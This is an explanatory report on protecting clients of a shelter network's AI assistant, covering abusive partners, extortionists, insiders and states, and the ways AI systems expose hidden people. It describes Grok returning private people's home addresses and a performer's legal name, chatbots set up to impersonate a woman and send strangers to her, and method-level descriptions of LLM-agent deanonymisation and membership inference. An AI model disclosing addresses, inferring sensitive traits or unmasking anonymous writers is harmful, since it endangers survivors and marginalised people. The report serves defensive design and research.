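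For the shelter assistant, the obvious weak point is the client's phone. A password does not stop an abusive partner who knows it, and a second password does not help if he can force her to type both. It is safer to assume that he will sometimes be the one typing. The chat should open without showing earlier messages, and its notifications should not mention a shelter. The assistant should never give out a shelter's address, even to a client who seems to have forgotten it. A caseworker can call her back at an agreed time instead.

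This will annoy some clients at a bad moment. Hiding old messages can also lose evidence, and abusers had already found and deleted the records that nine survivors in New York kept of their abuse. The assistant could let a client send such records to her caseworker without keeping a copy on the phone.

### The harasser or extortionist

Some attackers harm their targets without access to their devices. James Florence harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to impersonate them, post fake sexual images of them, and urge strangers to contact them. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking, among other charges, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

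Florence set up at least three chatbots with one woman's name, picture and other personal details. They held sexual conversations with strangers on several platforms and told those strangers how to contact or find her. The office's earlier release, *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* (2025), alleged that the chatbots conversed by text or voice. Unlike a man impersonating a woman by hand, chatbots don't need sleep and can hold many conversations at once. The people who then turned up or wrote to her might have believed that she had invited them.

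Florence knew his victims, many of whom were relatives or close friends, and he was an IT professional who had worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for ten years. He broke into some of the victims' accounts and used his training to hide his identity. He therefore fits neither the skilled stranger nor the interface-only attacker. Nothing in the releases suggests that making the chatbots required his technical expertise.

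A better password would not have protected the woman, because Florence controlled the accounts the chatbots ran on. Targets are often not users, so a company that lets people create characters needs a way for non-users to report one, and staff who can remove it within hours. The company could also block characters from giving out a private person's address or phone number, which hardly any honest user would miss. Checking every character's name against real people would be much harder, because many invented names also belong to real people.

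Extortion needs even less technology when the secret is a fact about the target. *Almost half of LGBTQ+ teens face online blackmail* (Wetherill, November 2026) describes a study by the British children's charity NSPCC and two universities. The study surveyed 438 LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 19 and found that 47%, or about 206, had experienced online blackmail. Many cases involved a threat to out the victim.

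That share may not hold for LGBTQ+ teenagers in general. The study recruited through an open call, NSPCC's *Understanding LGBTQ+ Young People’s Online Blackmail Experiences*, and people who have been blackmailed have more reason to respond, although the call also invited those who just wanted to share their thoughts. The definition of blackmail is broad, covering anyone who threatens to share private things to get money, images or continued contact, or to keep someone in a relationship. The blackmailer could be a stranger, friend, relative or partner.

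Adults face the same threat. *Gay students extorted with 'outing' threats, hate crime inquiry hears* (Wetherill, 2026) describes how extortionists used gay dating apps to find men in Australia who had come from countries that criminalise homosexuality. A threat to tell someone's parents is far more powerful when the parents live where the police might act on the information.

Some attackers are strangers, but fewer than people tend to assume. UNICEF and its partners surveyed about 21,000 children aged 12 to 17 in 21 countries about online sexual exploitation and abuse. Horváth (2026) reports in *Az elkövető gyakran egy ismerős* that the child already knew the offender in 57% of cases and had met the offender online in 38%. Fewer than 1% of the children reported the abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline.

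Some existing remedies also don't cover threats of outing. Children in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual pictures of themselves taken down. Reports of sexual extortion to the service have already passed the total for 2025, and 95% involve boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. But the service has nothing to remove if a blackmailer only threatens to tell a boy's parents that he is gay.

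The shelter assistant should never confirm that a named person is a client, because the shelter serves gay and transgender teenagers and confirming it would out that person. The client chat also needs different advice for a frightened 15-year-old who is being blackmailed. Telling their parents is normally a good idea, but here it could reveal the very thing the blackmailer is threatening to expose.

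### The insider

Slupska and Tanczer observe that security engineers call an attacker with a valid login an "insider threat", but nearly always mean a rogue employee rather than a husband. The shelter network has to consider both kinds of attacker.

Some employees with access to records look people up for private reasons. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency reported to Congress 12 substantiated cases, over about ten years, in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. Several had looked up partners or former partners. One ran searches on six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. Some cases came to light only because the employee confessed, which suggests that others went undetected.

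Police databases have the same problem on a larger scale. The Associated Press found in 2016 that American police officers and staff had resigned or been fired or suspended more than 325 times in three years for misusing databases. In Queensland, Australia, a police officer looked up the address of a woman who had fled her violent former husband and gave it to the former husband, who was a friend of his. The officer pleaded guilty to computer hacking in 2019 and received a suspended sentence. The former husband could get the address without database access or technical skill because he knew someone with a login.

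Unlike an outside attacker, an insider has a legitimate login, so the designer has to decide what each worker may see after logging in. A caseworker with 30 clients does not normally need the other 11,970 sets of notes. The search tool makes these limits more urgent, because a plain question such as "Which clients come from Leicester?" can replace weeks of reading.

For emergencies at night, the tool could let the worker on duty open another caseworker's notes after typing a reason, and it could alert a manager immediately. This would deter people who would be ashamed to be caught, but not someone who needs only one address and doesn't mind losing the job. The rule requiring a second worker's approval could cover the most dangerous details, or the network could keep them out of the search. Someone other than the manager should also read the log from time to time, since a manager might use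 the tool to find a former partner.

### The state or other institution

Unlike the other attackers, a government can make its own access lawful. It may want to find people because of their religion, sexuality or migration status, and it can order whoever holds the records to hand them over.

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded every resident's religion on a registration card for ordinary administrative reasons. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used registration records to identify Jews for deportation. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, including a harsher occupation regime. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, 2001) counts the registration system among them.

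In March 1943 a resistance group that included Willem Arondéus, a gay artist, set fire to the Amsterdam registry. They destroyed only about 15% of the records, and the Germans executed Arondéus that July. It would have been much easier to leave religion off the cards than to destroy them.

Democracies have broken promises about data as well. The 1940 US census form promised confidentiality, and the law guaranteed it until Congress suspended the guarantee in 1942. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Anderson and Seltzer showed in 2007. A privacy policy does not bind a later government, and a company's promise is even weaker, because stored chats can pass to a new owner or a court.

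American forces and the Afghan government spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in Afghanistan, partly to identify insurgents. When their enemy, the Taliban, took Kabul in August 2021, it seized some of the handheld scanners used for this, The Intercept reported. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori wrote in MIT Technology Review that month about another database, the payroll system for the Afghan army and police. It held about half a million records with roughly 40 details each, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit.

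The payroll system was meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for soldiers who did not exist. It is unclear how much of the data the Taliban could use, but the equipment did not always protect what was stored on it. In 2022, German researchers bought an American scanner on eBay for $68 and found data on 2,632 people on its memory card, according to The New York Times.

Officials in the United States have recently tried to list transgender people. In 2022 the office of the Texas attorney general asked the state's Department of Public Safety for a list of people who had changed the sex on their driving licences, The Washington Post reported. The department found more than 16,000 changes over two years but could not produce the list, because its system did not separate transgender people from people correcting a clerical error. This gap in the data protected transgender people only for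 a time. In 2024 the department stopped making such changes and told staff to send the names of people who asked for one to a special email address.

Clinics hold more detailed records. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that treat transgender minors. Some of the subpoenas demanded patients' names. A federal judge blocked the one to Boston Children's Hospital that September. The hospital could afford to fight in court, but a small shelter network might not be able to.

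Governments can also be users of AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help writing a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers. Another had asked for promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI did not report that its models had done any of this monitoring.

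Banning the accounts was right but probably did little to stop the projects. A government can open new accounts or run a downloadable model on its own computers, and it already has the police records. The shelter network can't change any of that, but it can decide whether its own notes record a client's migration status, how long it keeps them, and whom it would have to ask before handing them over. Caseworkers need some of this information to help with an asylum claim, so leaving it out can make that help harder to give. The network should settle these questions before an official arrives with an order, because destroying records after that may be a crime.

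The four attackers compare as follows for the shelter assistant:

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Skill and knowledge | Power over the client | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner or relative | To find or control her | Her phone and perhaps her passwords | Little skill; knows her habits, friends and past | Violence, money, children, threats to report her | A chat that opens blank, discreet notifications, no shelter addresses in replies |
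| Harasser or extortionist | Money, sexual images, humiliation | The public website; no staff login | Skill varies; may know a single secret | Threats to tell her family or employer | No confirmation that anyone is a client, advice that does not out her, a way for non-users to complain |
| Insider | Curiosity, a grudge, a favour for a friend | A staff login | No special skill; can read what the login opens | Influence over her place and her case | Access to assigned clients only, a stated reason for exceptions, independent checks of the log |
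| State or other institution | To identify people by a sensitive trait | Court orders, new laws, seizure | Expert staff; other records to match against the notes | Detention, prosecution, deportation | Fewer sensitive fields, early deletion, a legal plan made in advance |

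## How AI systems expose people who have reason to stay hidden

An AI system may give a violent husband, a blackmailer or a hostile official information about the person they are after, even without a security breach. It may repeat something from its training data, publish a chat the writer thought was private, gather records scattered across the web, infer a trait from the way someone writes, or identify the author of an anonymous post. In many of these cases somebody could already see the information, so companies can defend the result by saying it was public anyway.

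### When passing on a fact becomes exposure

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum answers that defence with *contextual integrity*, her view that people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) used it to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which was hard to condemn under older theories because anyone may look at a person in the street.

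*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes. That condition might be that the recipient keeps a confidence, that the subject agrees, or that a law requires disclosure. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. A client loses no privacy when she tells her caseworker why she left home, or when the caseworker tells the client's lawyer.

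In a hypothetical case, Yusuf, a refugee from a country that imprisons gay men, sings in a gay men's choir in Leeds. The choir prints his name in its concert programme and puts the programme on its website. A year later his brother, who still lives in their home country, asks a chatbot what Yusuf is doing these days.

| | The concert | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The choir | A company's chatbot |
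| Recipient | The audience | His brother |
| Subject | Yusuf | Yusuf |
| Type of information | He sings in a gay men's choir | He sings in a gay men's choir |
| Condition | The choir gives it to people who come to hear it | The chatbot gives it to anyone who types his name |

The recipient and the condition differ between the two columns, and the second flow outs Yusuf to his family. Someone who checked only whether the information was public, or only whether it was sensitive, would miss this because the answer is the same for both columns. The choir's website had already weakened the original condition, but his brother would have needed to know about the choir to look there.

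Nissenbaum makes the same argument about court records. Readers once had to travel to the courthouse and ask for a paper file, which kept out nearly everyone without a serious reason. Putting the records online removes that barrier, although officials who do so tend to say that nothing has changed because the files were always public. The records can include a woman's application for protection from her husband, which may contain her new address.

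In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok reportedly published an adult performer's legal name and date of birth when nobody had asked for them. She said she had worked to keep both private, and that accounts impersonating her under her legal name then appeared. A bank clerk who knew her legal name from her account would plainly be breaking a norm by announcing it to her audience.

The theory's presumption in favour of existing norms is a weakness that matters to marginalised people. In some families the norm is that a father may know everything about his daughter. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may be right that norms often survive because they suit the powerful. She therefore adds a further test of whose interests a flow of information serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it helps the setting serve its purpose. Patients who expect their doctors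 to disclose what they say will lie to them or stay away, and clients of a shelter would do the same. A father's claim to his daughter's case notes therefore fails the test, even if his family's norms support it.

### Repeating training data

Language models can reproduce passages from the text that developers trained them on. For ordinary web text, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, consider this danger overrated, because a model rarely repeats word for word a passage that occurred fewer than four times in its training data. They worry more about *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, often going over it several times. They cite a study in which fine-tuning raised the rate of memorisation from between 0 and 5% to between 60 and 75%. (Lee Luda's replies leaked addresses more directly, since the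 chatbot picked them from a database of real messages.)

The shelter network might want to fine-tune a model on its case notes to write in its caseworkers' style. Even if the model never repeated a sentence from the notes, it could still reveal who the clients are. In a *membership inference* attack, someone works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026), in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, ran such attacks on models fine-tuned on social media posts and reached a score of up to 0.81, which means that an attack given one text from the training data and one from outside it would pick out the training text 81% of the time. An attacker who established that notes about a woman were in the shelter's training data would know that she had been a client. The attacker would need a text close to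 the real note, so the danger comes mostly from insiders and people who have seen part of her file.

A model can also retain facts about a person without memorising any sentence from its training text. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested AI models on 822 interviews that another model had written from public facts about real people, without their names. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, named the right person in 15 to 28% of cases without searching the web. All these people had publicised themselves on Reddit, so a model is likely to retain far less about somebody who avoids attention. But if a downloadable model does retain facts about such a person, nobody can remove those facts from every copy.

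### Interfaces that publish private chats

A company can expose its users through a badly designed sharing feature. In April 2025, Meta launched an app for its AI assistant with a feed that showed other people's conversations. In June, TechCrunch and other outlets found medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses in the feed. Meta replied that chats stayed private unless users chose to share them. Users did have to press a share button and then confirm the post, but many evidently had not understood that strangers would read it.

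Share links caused a similar problem. When a user presses a button to share a conversation with a friend, the chatbot creates a web page that search engines can list. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok chats, which included hundreds of sensitive prompts, such as medical and psychological questions. Mireshghallah and Li recount that Google also listed shared ChatGPT conversations. Users had agreed to share their conversations with one friend, but the search listings made them available to everyone.

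Nobody knows how many of the people who wrote those chats were identifiable. But a chat without a name can still include a street, an employer and an illness, and women asking about leaving a husband tend to describe him.

Some companies have exposed chats through carelessness. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. A month later, a breach at OmniGPT, a service that gives access to several chatbots, compromised more than 34 million messages. Deleting old chats would have reduced the number exposed in both cases, though a better interface would not have prevented either.

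The shelter assistant's client chat doesn't need a share button, because a client who wants to show someone a conversation can show them her phone.

### Gathering scattered records

*Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) describes a test of the free web version of Grok. The reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, in prompts as simple as the name and the word "address". Ten queries returned a correct, current home address straight away. Seven more returned a former home address, and four included a correct work address. Grok declined outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused comparable requests.

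Thirty-three names are too few to give a reliable rate, and the article does not explain how the reporters chose them. The result still shows that Grok had no working safeguard against such requests. Even an answer with an old address could be dangerous, because Grok often added phone numbers, lists of relatives and the relatives' addresses, which the reporters had not requested.

In about a dozen cases, Grok returned details of other people, often listing several with similar names and their supposed addresses. Someone acting on such a list might threaten the wrong person at home.

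*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that at least some of the addresses came from *data brokers*, companies that collect and sell personal information. Brokers copy property registers, court files and other public records, link them to a name, and sell the result for a few dollars or less. Abusers have used these sites for decades to find people, and Sherman writes that the harm falls mainly on women, including women of colour, LGBTQ people and children. He blames the brokers for the trade. A determined stalker could find many of these addresses without Grok, but the brokers' sites are crowded and confusing, and some charge money. Grok searched them, compared the results with social media and workplace pages, and answered in seconds for free. This makes the most difference to someone acting on anger that might pass within a week.

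Sherman also asked four other chatbots for a person's address. All refused, but when he asked where else to look, Gemini and ChatGPT described the kinds of sites and records that hold addresses. Deciding how a chatbot should handle such follow-up questions is a conversation design problem, because tenants, creditors and relatives who have lost touch ask them too.

AI search tools can also gather scattered records other than addresses. Mireshghallah and Li describe tools that turned up transgender people's *deadnames*, the names they used before transition. A deadname in an old school newsletter may do no harm for years, until a search tool outs the person by placing it beside their current name and employer. In April 2025, users of the Chinese social network Weibo discovered that its AI search could summarise personal details about someone from an account name, and suspected that it also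 drew on private posts.

Researchers have largely neglected how AI systems can expose people by gathering public information about them. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 48.4% concerned leaks of training data and 0.2%, or about three papers, concerned gathering public information about a person.

### Inferring a trait

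People can sometimes work out a fact that appears in no record. In an old story that Nissenbaum retells, a priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then arrives and says he was the first person to confess to the priest. The other guests now know that he is the murderer, although neither man told them so.

In the best-known attempt to infer sexual orientation by computer, published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University used 35,326 facial photographs of white Americans from a dating site. When comparing a gay man with a straight man, their classifier correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. They presented the result as a warning about privacy and suggested that hormones before birth might shape gay people's faces differently.

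Critics doubted that the classifier had found anything about faces. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans the same year and found that gay and straight people differed on average in habits such as wearing glasses, make-up or a beard. Differences in grooming and camera angle could account for much of the result. In 2019 John Leuner repeated the study with new photographs and found that a classifier still did better than chance when he heavily blurred the faces.

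The critics had the better explanation, but such a tool could still do harm, because police could use its predictions whether it had detected a jawline or a haircut. It would probably work worst on the people with most to fear, though. The dating photographs came from men who had said whom they wanted to meet, and a man who hides his sexuality has good reason to dress like everybody else.

Text is easier to collect than photographs of faces. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used more than a million comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. They turned each comment into a list of numbers and trained simple classifiers to predict these traits from the lists. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most members of a group and mislabels few others. Averaged over the two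 groups for each trait, the classifiers' scores were higher than those from always guessing the most common group by 0.25 for gender and for being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for personality.

Those gains are smaller than they sound. In an evenly divided population, always giving the same answer scores 0.33 on this measure and tossing a coin scores 0.50, so a classifier that gains 0.25 over the same-answer baseline reaches only 0.58. Agarwalla and Sayer had also searched for promising pairs of forum and trait before the final test, and some writers simply stated the trait, as in "I'm a single male". They did not test sexual orientation or religion. The study therefore establishes little more than that short comments carry some signal about their writers' traits.

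An attacker can usually draw on many comments and a more capable model than a simple classifier. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, given many comments by the same Reddit user, could infer traits such as location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy. Goswami and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on analysing social media text, including 29 on detecting a writer's native language and 24 on detecting dialect, and warned that both kinds of detection can expose ethnicity or migration. Only 12 of the 203 papers described explicit methods for anonymising the text.

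Models may also guess who a writer is when they have no evidence. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clue to the writer's identity, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, wealth and education, and whether the writer lived in a town or the country. The right response was to decline, which GPT-5 almost always did, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time. Most guesses were for the majority or better-off group: male, white, urban, wealthy or educated.

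The researchers had asked for a guess, so the test measured whether models would speculate on request, not how often they do so unprompted. Instructions that encouraged the models to abstain greatly reduced the guessing. Still, staff do ask for guesses. If a caseworker asked the shelter assistant to fill in the blanks on a client's form, a baseless guess about ethnicity could enter the file and look like something the client had said.

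### Why wrong labels also endanger people

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 people have a trait, and that a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everybody else. Then 500 people have the trait and 9,500 do not, so

$$\text{rightly flagged} = 0.80 \times 500 = 400$$

$$\text{wrongly flagged} = 0.10 \times 9{,}500 = 950$$

The classifier flags 1,350 people, of whom 400 (30%) have the trait. It also misses 100 people who have it. Most of the flags are wrong because far more people lack the trait than have it. If only 1% had it, the classifier would flag 80 people correctly and 990 wrongly.

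A seller could still truthfully advertise this product as nearly 90% accurate, because it gives the correct answer for 400 people with the trait and 8,550 without it. A program that labelled nobody as having the trait would be 95% accurate. Wang and Kosinski's study raises the same problem, because picking the gay man out of a pair is much easier than finding gay men in a crowd where most men are straight.

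The 950 people are in danger because whoever punishes a trait acts on the label, even if it is wrong. A straight man whom software has marked as gay cannot prove to the police or his father that he is straight, because a gay man would also deny being gay. He has had no reason to save money or arrange to stay with a friend, as someone who knew he was at risk might have done, and he finds out about the label when people come to his door. Each false alarm can also expose others if the police search the man's phone and question his contacts.

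Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would miss more of the people it is meant to identify. A persecuting government may not mind false alarms much. A more accurate classifier would do more harm to the 400, so accuracy does not justify building one.

### Putting a name to anonymous words

*Re-identification* means working out who a person is from data that carries no name. Suppose a shelter publishes an anonymous story by a former client in a town of 50,000. She mentions that she speaks Tamil, moved to the town last year and has twins. If 1 person in 200 speaks Tamil, 1 in 10 moved there last year, and 1 in 50 has twins, and if these facts are independent, the expected number of people with all three is

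$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.5$$

Besides the writer, an average of 0.5 people in town would fit the description by chance. The probability that nobody else fits is therefore about $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. One more fact that only a tenth of people share would raise it to 95%.

Facts about people are often correlated. If half of the town's Tamil speakers arrived last year, the expected number of people who fit her description rises to 2.5, which protects her a little. But a husband would not need the arithmetic, because he already knows that his wife speaks Tamil and has twins, and he would learn from the story which town she is in.

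Until recently, the effort needed to identify pseudonymous writers helped protect them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that effort AI removes. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers from these users' profiles, then had an AI agent with web search try to name each user. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Its *recall*, the share of users it named correctly, was therefore 67%, and its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

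A second test starts from a known person and looks for her anonymous account, which is closer to what a stalker would do. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Models summarised what each account revealed, narrowed the field to the 100 most similar accounts, and compared those in detail. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the matches, while a method adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings in the 2000s found 0.1%. A third test examined the kind of gap a survivor relies on when she abandons an old account and opens a new one. The researchers split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart and matched about a third of the users at the same precision.

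People are much easier to identify when they have written more. Lermen and colleagues matched people across different Reddit forums using only the films they discussed. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News users had published their names, so they were probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Interview transcripts that Anthropic released in 2025 give a better idea of the risk to others. The company had used an AI to interview 1,250 professionals about their work, and it removed some identifying details before the release. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li matched scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. Other papers then attacked the same transcripts, including *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*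 (2026).

| People | Identified | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| 24 scientists who described specific projects | 6 (25%) | Li |
| 33 scientists who described past research | 9 (27%) | Lermen and colleagues |
| All 1,250 professionals | 43 (3.4%) | Wen and Li |
| All 1,250 professionals | 53 (4.2%) | *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* |

These people had not announced who they were, so the researchers could count only matches supported by good evidence. Some of those matches may be wrong, and the true figures could also be higher. The risk in 2026 was a few per cent for most people and far greater for those whose work leaves a public trail. A few per cent of the shelter network's 12,000 clients would be several hundred people.

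Wen and Li built their 822 synthetic interviews because they needed cases with a known answer. With web search, the best of 15 model configurations identified about 48% of the people. Wen and Li also masked names, places and organisations in a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. A job, a project and a span of years can together identify someone without a name, so stored notes need stronger protection than the removal of names.

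An instruction not to identify anyone worked better, cutting the average success rate on those interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a person's name, its search had already found it, so the name would be in the system's logs.

When a search had found the right person but the model chose somebody else, it usually named a specific individual. An attacker can filter out many of these errors by keeping only the answers that the model marks as highly confident. For the six strongest configurations with search, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker who skips this step is more likely to blame the wrong person.

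### Faces and photographs

Face search works much like account matching. Software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest lists among those made from a collection of pictures. Clearview AI, an American company that sells this service to police forces, had copied more than 30 billion photographs from the internet by 2024, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined it €30.5 million. Other face search engines are open to the public. In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected one of these to camera glasses and a language model, and showed that the combination could find the names and addresses of some strangers they passed. They did not release the software.

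A face search can link a photo of a woman at a Pride march to her photo on an employer's website, even if she never put her name to the march photo. She cannot change her face as she might change a username, and she may not know that a bystander photographed her.

A photograph can also reveal where someone is without showing their face. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in April 2025 people began uploading pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, and its newest models often identified the locations. The evidence comes from news reports and users' posts, which favour successes, so it doesn't show how often the models get locations wrong. But a woman in hiding who sends her mother a picture of the view from her new window has to assume that somebody could use it to find her street.

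### Inferred traits under EU law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process data about ethnicity, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The main authority on traits that data reveals only indirectly is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022).

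The case came from Lithuania, where people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". Inside Privacy explains that an official body published the declarations online and penalised a man who had not filed one. The form did not ask about sexuality, but a man who named his male partner would reveal it. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes the Court's conclusion that a partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation. Publishing the name therefore counts as processing sensitive data.

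The ruling does not settle how strongly data must hint at a sensitive trait to count as sensitive. A surname can suggest an ethnicity and a diet can suggest a religion, so on a broad reading almost every database would contain sensitive data, and organisations that applied this reading could hardly operate.

A later case, *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, helps people who have been falsely labelled. Someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian website that presented a woman as offering sexual services. EU Law Analysis (2025) reports that the Court treated the claim about her sex life as sensitive data whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, Article 9 still applies when a company wrongly infers and records that a man is gay.

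The AI Act goes further for biometric data, meaning data from a person's face, voice or other bodily or behavioural characteristics. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use such data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Nobody may sell or use a version of Wang and Kosinski's classifier for that purpose in the EU, although the Act exempts systems built solely for research. Article 5 also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

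The ban on sorting people has large gaps. It does not mention gender identity or migration status, and it allows the police to do some sorting of biometric data. It also does not cover ordinary text, so if a program infers from a man's messages that he is gay, only the GDPR applies.

Britain kept Article 9 when it left the EU, though its courts do not have to follow the Lithuanian ruling. If they did, the shelter network could not make its notes safe by deleting the field for sexual orientation, because a woman's file might still list her wife as her emergency contact.

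## Methods for finding misuses before release

Before anyone uses a system, several methods can catch details that a designer could easily overlook, such as the wife named as an emergency contact. Most involve taking a function built to help people and identifying who could use it to do harm.

### Abuse cases and misuse cases

Software engineers often plan a system by writing *use cases*, short accounts of someone using it to get something done. In one use case for the shelter assistant, a caseworker types a client's name and gets the date of her court hearing. John McDermott and Chris Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, proposed writing similar accounts of harm. They defined an *abuse case* as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors, or someone else with a stake in it. (Their "abuse"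 includes attacks on computers as well as on people.)

The team starts with its use cases and a list of possible attackers. For each attacker, it writes down their resources, skills and aims, then the steps they would take from opening the system to doing the harm. It also notes which privileges those steps require, because removing a privilege that honest users never need is an easy defence. The result is a set of scenarios in ordinary language that both customers and security specialists can read.

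Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, two Norwegian researchers, developed *misuse cases* from 2000 onwards. They drew the harmful scenarios in black on the same diagram as the useful ones, so readers could see which function each misuse threatened and which measure would reduce it. In the procedure they published in 2005, the team lists what is worth protecting, sets security goals for each item, identifies threats to those goals, estimates the risk of each threat, and writes requirements for the software.

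Each new safeguard can also be misused, so the team has to repeat the exercise on it. Suppose the client chat locks after five wrong passcodes. That stops a husband from guessing his wife's passcode, but it also lets him lock her out on a night when she needs a shelter bed.

In 2009, Opdahl and Sindre compared misuse cases with *attack trees*, which put the attacker's goal at the top and branch downwards into the ways of reaching it. In two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, each person used both methods to look for security threats. They found more threats with attack trees, especially when they were not given a ready-made diagram of use cases. How much participants liked a method did not correlate with how many threats they found using it, which is a reason to distrust the many evaluations that mainly ask users whether a tool helped.

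The experiments counted threats, and a longer list is not always better. Even so, a team that wants to use misuse cases could reasonably start by drawing an attack tree with the attacker's goal, such as "find out where she lives", at the top.

### Misusability cases

Workers sometimes expose people without meaning any harm. Shamal Faily and Ivan Fléchais proposed *misusability cases*, scenarios in which a design decision makes a system awkward to use, which leads someone to use it unsafely. The team starts with the design decision and a realistic description of the user and the job. It then works out where the design gets in the user's way, what shortcut the user would take, and what that shortcut would expose. The result is a scenario and a change to the design.

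For example, the shelter network might log staff out of the search tool after two minutes. A night worker with six new arrivals would get tired of logging in and paste the clients' details into a group chat on her personal phone. Anyone who picked up a colleague's phone could then read them. A team that considered only malicious users would probably have set an even shorter time limit.

### Abuser and survivor archetypes

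Eva PenzeyMoog's book *Design for Safety* (2021) describes a method that starts from people instead of the product's functions. The design team first researches how abusers have used similar products, and talks to advocates and survivors. It then writes two kinds of *archetype*, or short profile. An abuser archetype describes someone who wants to use the product to hurt a particular person, and a survivor archetype describes the person being abused. PenzeyMoog recommends writing more than one survivor archetype, because a woman who knows that her husband is tracking her needs a way to stop it, while a woman who only suspects it needs a way to find out.

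The team then brainstorms what could go wrong, designs solutions, and tests them from both sides. In the abuser's test, a team member tries to reach the abuser's goal, and the design passes if the attempt fails. In the survivor's test, somebody checks whether the survivor could discover what is happening and regain control.

For the shelter assistant, one abuser archetype might be Martin, whose wife Claire has left him. He still pays for her phone, knows her passcode, and wants to know which town she is in. Claire has noticed that he mentions things she has told only the chat. Most teams would think of a couple like this, but they might not think of a father who wants his transgender son back home. The father would pass a check designed to keep out husbands. He may also have legal rights over his son, and a caseworker may be inclined to believe him.

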